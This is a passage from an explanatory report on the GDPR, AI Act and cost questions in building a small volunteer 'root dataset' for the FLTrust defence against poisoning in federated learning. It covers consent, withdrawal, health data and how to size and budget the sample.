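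Operators may still need to rely on legitimate interests, because FLTrust reads every client's individual updates, which may be personal data that the volunteers' consent can't cover. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees the EU's own institutions) and Spain's privacy regulator, warns operators not to assume that updates are anonymous. It says that reconstructing training data from them is difficult and often impossible, but that operators must assess the risk case by case. Suliman and Leith's recovery of typed sentences suggests that the risk is high for a keyboard.

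The necessity test makes the encrypted versions of FLTrust more important. If it is practical for a server to compute trust scores without reading the updates, its operator will find it harder to argue that reading them is necessary.

### Why employees' consent is doubtful

Regulators regard employees as among the least able to refuse a request for their data, though they looked like the easiest people to ask. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote in its opinion on data processing at work that employees are ["seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent"] because they depend on their employer. An engineer whose manager asks for a hundred private messages may worry about looking uncooperative, even if the manager would never hold a refusal against anyone.

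The EDPB allows exceptions when a refusal has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, an employer asks staff whether they agree to appear in the background of a film being shot in their office, and anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. An operator could try to create similar conditions by having an outside firm recruit staff for the sample and never telling managers who took part.

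Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* describes how the Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC for relying on its staff's consent when this wasn't appropriate. According to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*, the regulator's position is that once someone withdraws consent, the processing can't continue on another legal basis.

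How easily an operator can legally collect data from its staff depends on what they provide. If an employee photographs road signs or types made-up sentences during working hours, the examples contain little about the employee, and the operator can probably rely on the employment contract or its legitimate interests. If the employee uses the keyboard all day and the operator collects what they type, the examples include messages to family and doctors. Cao and colleagues' suggestion covers both kinds. The first is legally easier to collect, but the second is more like the data on other users' phones.

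### Health data, children and people who never agreed

Using health data requires explicit consent or another exception from a short list. To give explicit consent, a person has to state their agreement, for example by signing a form. The EDPB also suggests a two-step check in which the person replies "I agree" to an email and then confirms through a link or a code. A hospital collecting pictures of skin lesions could get explicit consent without much trouble, but it would have to make clear to patients that refusing won't affect their treatment.

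Hospitals may have another option, because the GDPR has an exception for scientific research with suitable safeguards. The EDPB limits "research" to projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field. A multi-hospital study of cancer diagnosis could qualify, but a company's project to protect its commercial keyboard app from attackers probably wouldn't.

Where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets users consent for themselves from age 16, and each country can lower that age to 13. Below it, a parent has to agree, and the operator must tell the child that they can withdraw the consent once they reach it. Many operators will prefer to recruit only adults, which is simpler but leaves out teenagers, whose typing may be unusual enough to get low trust scores.

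The hardest case is the person who appears in someone else's data. A volunteer who shares the message "Anna's biopsy came back positive" can consent for themselves, but the message is about Anna's health. The operator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in using ordinary information about other people, such as "Anna is late again". Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions for health data, so the operator would need Anna's explicit consent or some other exception, and it seldom has either.

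In practice, it would have to delete such messages, ideally on the volunteer's phone before anyone else sees them. Replacing "Anna" with another name may not be enough if the volunteer's identity makes it easy to guess who Anna is. Faces and number plates in photographs raise the same problem. Deleting this material also makes the sample less typical, because people often write about illness and about each other. Set passages avoid the privacy problem but are even less like ordinary typing.

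### What happens when a volunteer withdraws

Volunteers can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. If they joined by tapping a button in the app, they should be able to leave the same way. The EDPB says a festival would break this rule if it collected consent with one click online but made people phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it, even if the call was free.

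If a root dataset holds 300 examples, ten from each of 30 volunteers, and one volunteer withdraws during training, the operator has to stop using that person's ten examples and delete them unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. This includes the labels and any copies that annotators hold. To find the examples, the operator needs a record of who supplied each one, so it can't remove every identifier on the first day and still honour later withdrawals.

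In the next round, the server computes the reference update from the other 290 examples. If it uses the whole sample in one step, the new reference is

g₀′ = (300·g₀ − 10·a) / 290

where g₀ is the reference update with all 300 examples and a is the average update from the ten deleted ones. With the illustrative figures used earlier (v = 1,000 and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's examples), the effective sample size falls from 107 to 104 and the reference turns by about 10 degrees. That is small, given that a reference from such a sample would already be about 72 degrees off the true direction. Losing the only volunteer who writes in a particular language would matter more, so an operator with quotas should keep a few people in reserve.

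According to the EDPB, processing that took place before a user withdrew consent remains lawful if the consent was valid, so the operator doesn't seem to have to retrain the model. The deleted examples still affect the model, though, because they helped determine how much weight each client received in the rounds before the withdrawal.

According to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so the model may still contain personal data. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators will look at the model's design and how well it resists known attacks. They may also expect more testing of a model that anyone can get hold of than of one that only staff can use. Anyone can get hold of a keyboard model that runs on users' phones, as Suliman and Leith showed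 by extracting Gboard's.

In FLTrust, the server never adds the reference update to the model. With 100 clients, the root dataset affects each round only through 100 trust scores and the length of the reference update. This leaves much less room for a volunteer's words to end up in the parameters than training on the examples would. Over 2,000 rounds, the server still uses about 200,000 such numbers, so this doesn't prove that the model is anonymous, but it should make anonymity easier to argue.

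The reference updates are riskier because they are computed from volunteers' text, and Suliman and Leith's method might recover words from them. An operator that keeps old reference updates for debugging should delete them when a volunteer withdraws, or preferably after every round. Nie and colleagues' design sends a reference model to every client, so the operator can't delete all the copies.

The consequences are more serious if the consent was never valid. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists measures regulators can impose, including fines, temporary restrictions and the erasure of unlawfully processed data. The EDPB says regulators should decide case by case whether the violation also makes later use of the model unlawful. If the operator can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it.

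### What regulators say about federated learning

Regulators generally like federated learning. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* states that it reduces the data organisations share and limits the damage from a breach, since no central store holds everyone's data. It adds that consent is simpler to manage when training data stay on the device. An opt-in sample loses some of these advantages for the people who join it, because the operator must protect a central store of their data and process withdrawals.

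The same report describes poisoning as a serious threat and acknowledges that a server can't check data it never sees. It rates "active" defences, which test clients' models and remove the poisoned ones, as the most promising. One quality check it suggests is to add a client's model to the shared one and see whether the predictions improve, which normally requires test data on the server.

The report also suggests giving more weight to clients whose data statistically resemble other clients' data. This could harm honest minorities in the same way as FLTrust's scores, and the report separately tells developers to keep checking for bias. The regulators' advice is therefore compatible with using a small trusted sample, but an operator would still have to justify its own.

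### Changes to the GDPR that are not yet law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21, 2026 that the member states had agreed their position. The European Parliament hasn't yet agreed its own, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions will then negotiate a final text. The existing rules still apply as of December 2026.

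The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, and the Council decided to keep the current one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council would also add safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI models.

According to Rudl, the Council wants to let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, provided that people can object. This is the most relevant change for a root dataset. If it becomes law and covers scoring as well as training, an operator could draw a random sample from everyone who hasn't objected, which would involve far less self-selection than using volunteers. But the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests in principle, so the change might mainly reduce legal uncertainty.

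The European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data-protection rights, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of German news reports on the package.

### Whether the AI Act covers a root dataset

The EU's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It doesn't mention root datasets, but its definition of validation data is broad enough to include data used to adjust how a system learns. A server uses a root dataset in this way when it sets the weight of each client's update, so a cautious operator of a high-risk system should assume that the rule applies.

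A keyboard isn't normally high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants is, and so are many medical devices that use AI. The rule could be demanding for these systems. If a device will mostly be used on older people, a sample with no patients over 70 would be hard to defend as representative, however well the server can use it to catch attackers.

These duties don't apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of an amendment to the Act in June 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety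 rules, such as medical devices.

### The same sample in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, so most of this applies there too. Birketts' *Greek Data Protection Authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* says that the British regulator's guidance follows the EDPB's on employees, treating their consent as doubtful but not forbidding employers from relying on it. A sample is slightly easier to collect in Britain because children can consent to online services from the age of 13 and there is no equivalent of the AI Act's rule on representative data.

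### The cost of 300 examples

The budget below is for 30 volunteers who each give ten examples. It uses Germany's 2026 minimum wage of €13.90 an hour for volunteers and annotators. The other figures, including €60 an hour for professional staff and all the working times, are assumptions that an operator should replace with its own figures.

| Item | Time | Cost | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and checking identity | 15 staff minutes per person | €450 | People |
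| Reading the information and consenting | 15 volunteer minutes per person | €104 | People |
| Consent records, questions and withdrawals | 10 staff minutes per person | €300 | People |
| Choosing or making the examples | 2 volunteer minutes per example | €139 | Examples |
| Three labels for each example | 1.5 annotator minutes per example | €104 | Examples |
| Review for private details and poisoning | 3 staff minutes per example | €900 | Examples |
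| Consent form and legal assessment | 40 staff hours | €2,400 | Neither |
| Secure storage and a deletion procedure | 24 staff hours | €1,440 | Neither |
| Total | | about €5,840 | |

Two thirds of the money goes on legal and engineering work that would cost the same for 3 volunteers as for 300. The volunteers get €243 between them, about €8 each, so doubling their pay would raise the total cost by only 4%. The expense of storing 300 messages or photographs comes from controlling who can open them, since the space itself costs almost nothing.

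The labels are cheap because anyone can recognise a frog or a ship. If three dermatologists paid €100 an hour each spent two minutes on every picture, the labels would cost €3,000 instead of €104. For next-word prediction, the operator can skip the labels.

The operator also has to renew the sample, because language changes, volunteers leave, and the EDPB recommends asking for consent again at appropriate intervals. If the operator replaces all 300 examples every year and spends 20 staff hours on updating the forms and checking the storage, each renewal costs about €3,200. Three years would then cost about €12,200, not counting a breach or a fine, which could cost far more.

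### How many people to pay

The operator can collect 300 examples from a few people or from many. In this budget, each extra person adds about €28 and each extra example about €3.80. The next table excludes the €3,840 in fixed costs and again uses an assumed correlation of 0.2 between examples from the same person.

| Volunteers | Examples each | Cost that depends on people | Cost that depends on examples | Effective sample size | Cost per effective example |
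|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | €285 | €1,143 | 44 | €32 |
| 30 | 10 | €854 | €1,143 | 107 | €19 |
| 60 | 5 | €1,709 | €1,143 | 167 | €17 |
| 100 | 3 | €2,848 | €1,143 | 214 | €19 |
| 300 | 1 | €8,543 | €1,143 | 300 | €32 |

Ten volunteers are the cheapest in total but poor value. Survey designers have a formula for the best number of examples per person, k:

k = √((cost per person / cost per example) × (1 − r)/r)

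where r is the correlation between one person's examples. Here it gives √(7.5 × 4), or about 5.5, which is why 60 people with five examples each come out best. If r were 0.05, as it might be for photographs of assigned objects, the best number would be about 12.

The formula ignores attackers. If 1% of volunteers are malicious, the chance that all of them are honest is 74% with 30 people and 55% with 60. Saving about €2 per effective example hardly justifies the added risk, so 30 people still seem a sensible choice for an operator worried about poisoned samples. Spending more on review could change this if reviewers can recognise poisoned examples.

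### How payment changes who agrees

The GDPR doesn't forbid paying volunteers. The EDPB says incentives are possible, but the operator has to show that people still agreed freely. It also says withdrawing must not cost anything, so an operator shouldn't ask for its €8 back when someone leaves. The operator can stop future rewards, though. In the guidelines, a shopper who withdraws consent to personalised discounts goes back to receiving general ones, and the EDPB doesn't count that as a penalty.

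Paying a flat amount for people's time seems safest. A large payment could pressure someone who badly needs the money, and a free subscription that people come to depend on could make it hard to leave.

Payment can also make a sample more typical. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, offered some people $5 to take part in an American survey. The money raised participation more among people who weren't active in their communities than among those who were, probably because active people were already inclined to help.

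As an invented example, suppose half of an app's users are active in this sense. Without payment, 4% of the active users and 1% of the others agree to share data, so active users make up 80% of the volunteers. If payment raises these rates to 5% and 4%, active users make up 56% of the volunteers, which is close to their 50% share of all users. Sharing private messages may put people off in ways that answering a survey doesn't.

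Payment could skew the sample in other ways. Eight euros means more to a student than to a surgeon, and it gives people a reason to sign up several times or send careless examples. Attackers don't need the money, but they benefit if the operator gets used to many new accounts applying.

An operator can measure these effects fairly cheaply by inviting users at random and offering payment to only half of them. It can then compare the two groups of volunteers by age, language and type of phone, and check which group's reference update agrees better with the average update from all clients. If the unpaid volunteers differ sharply from the paid ones, enthusiasm for the project is affecting who joins, and a sample of only unpaid volunteers would probably represent other users poorly.
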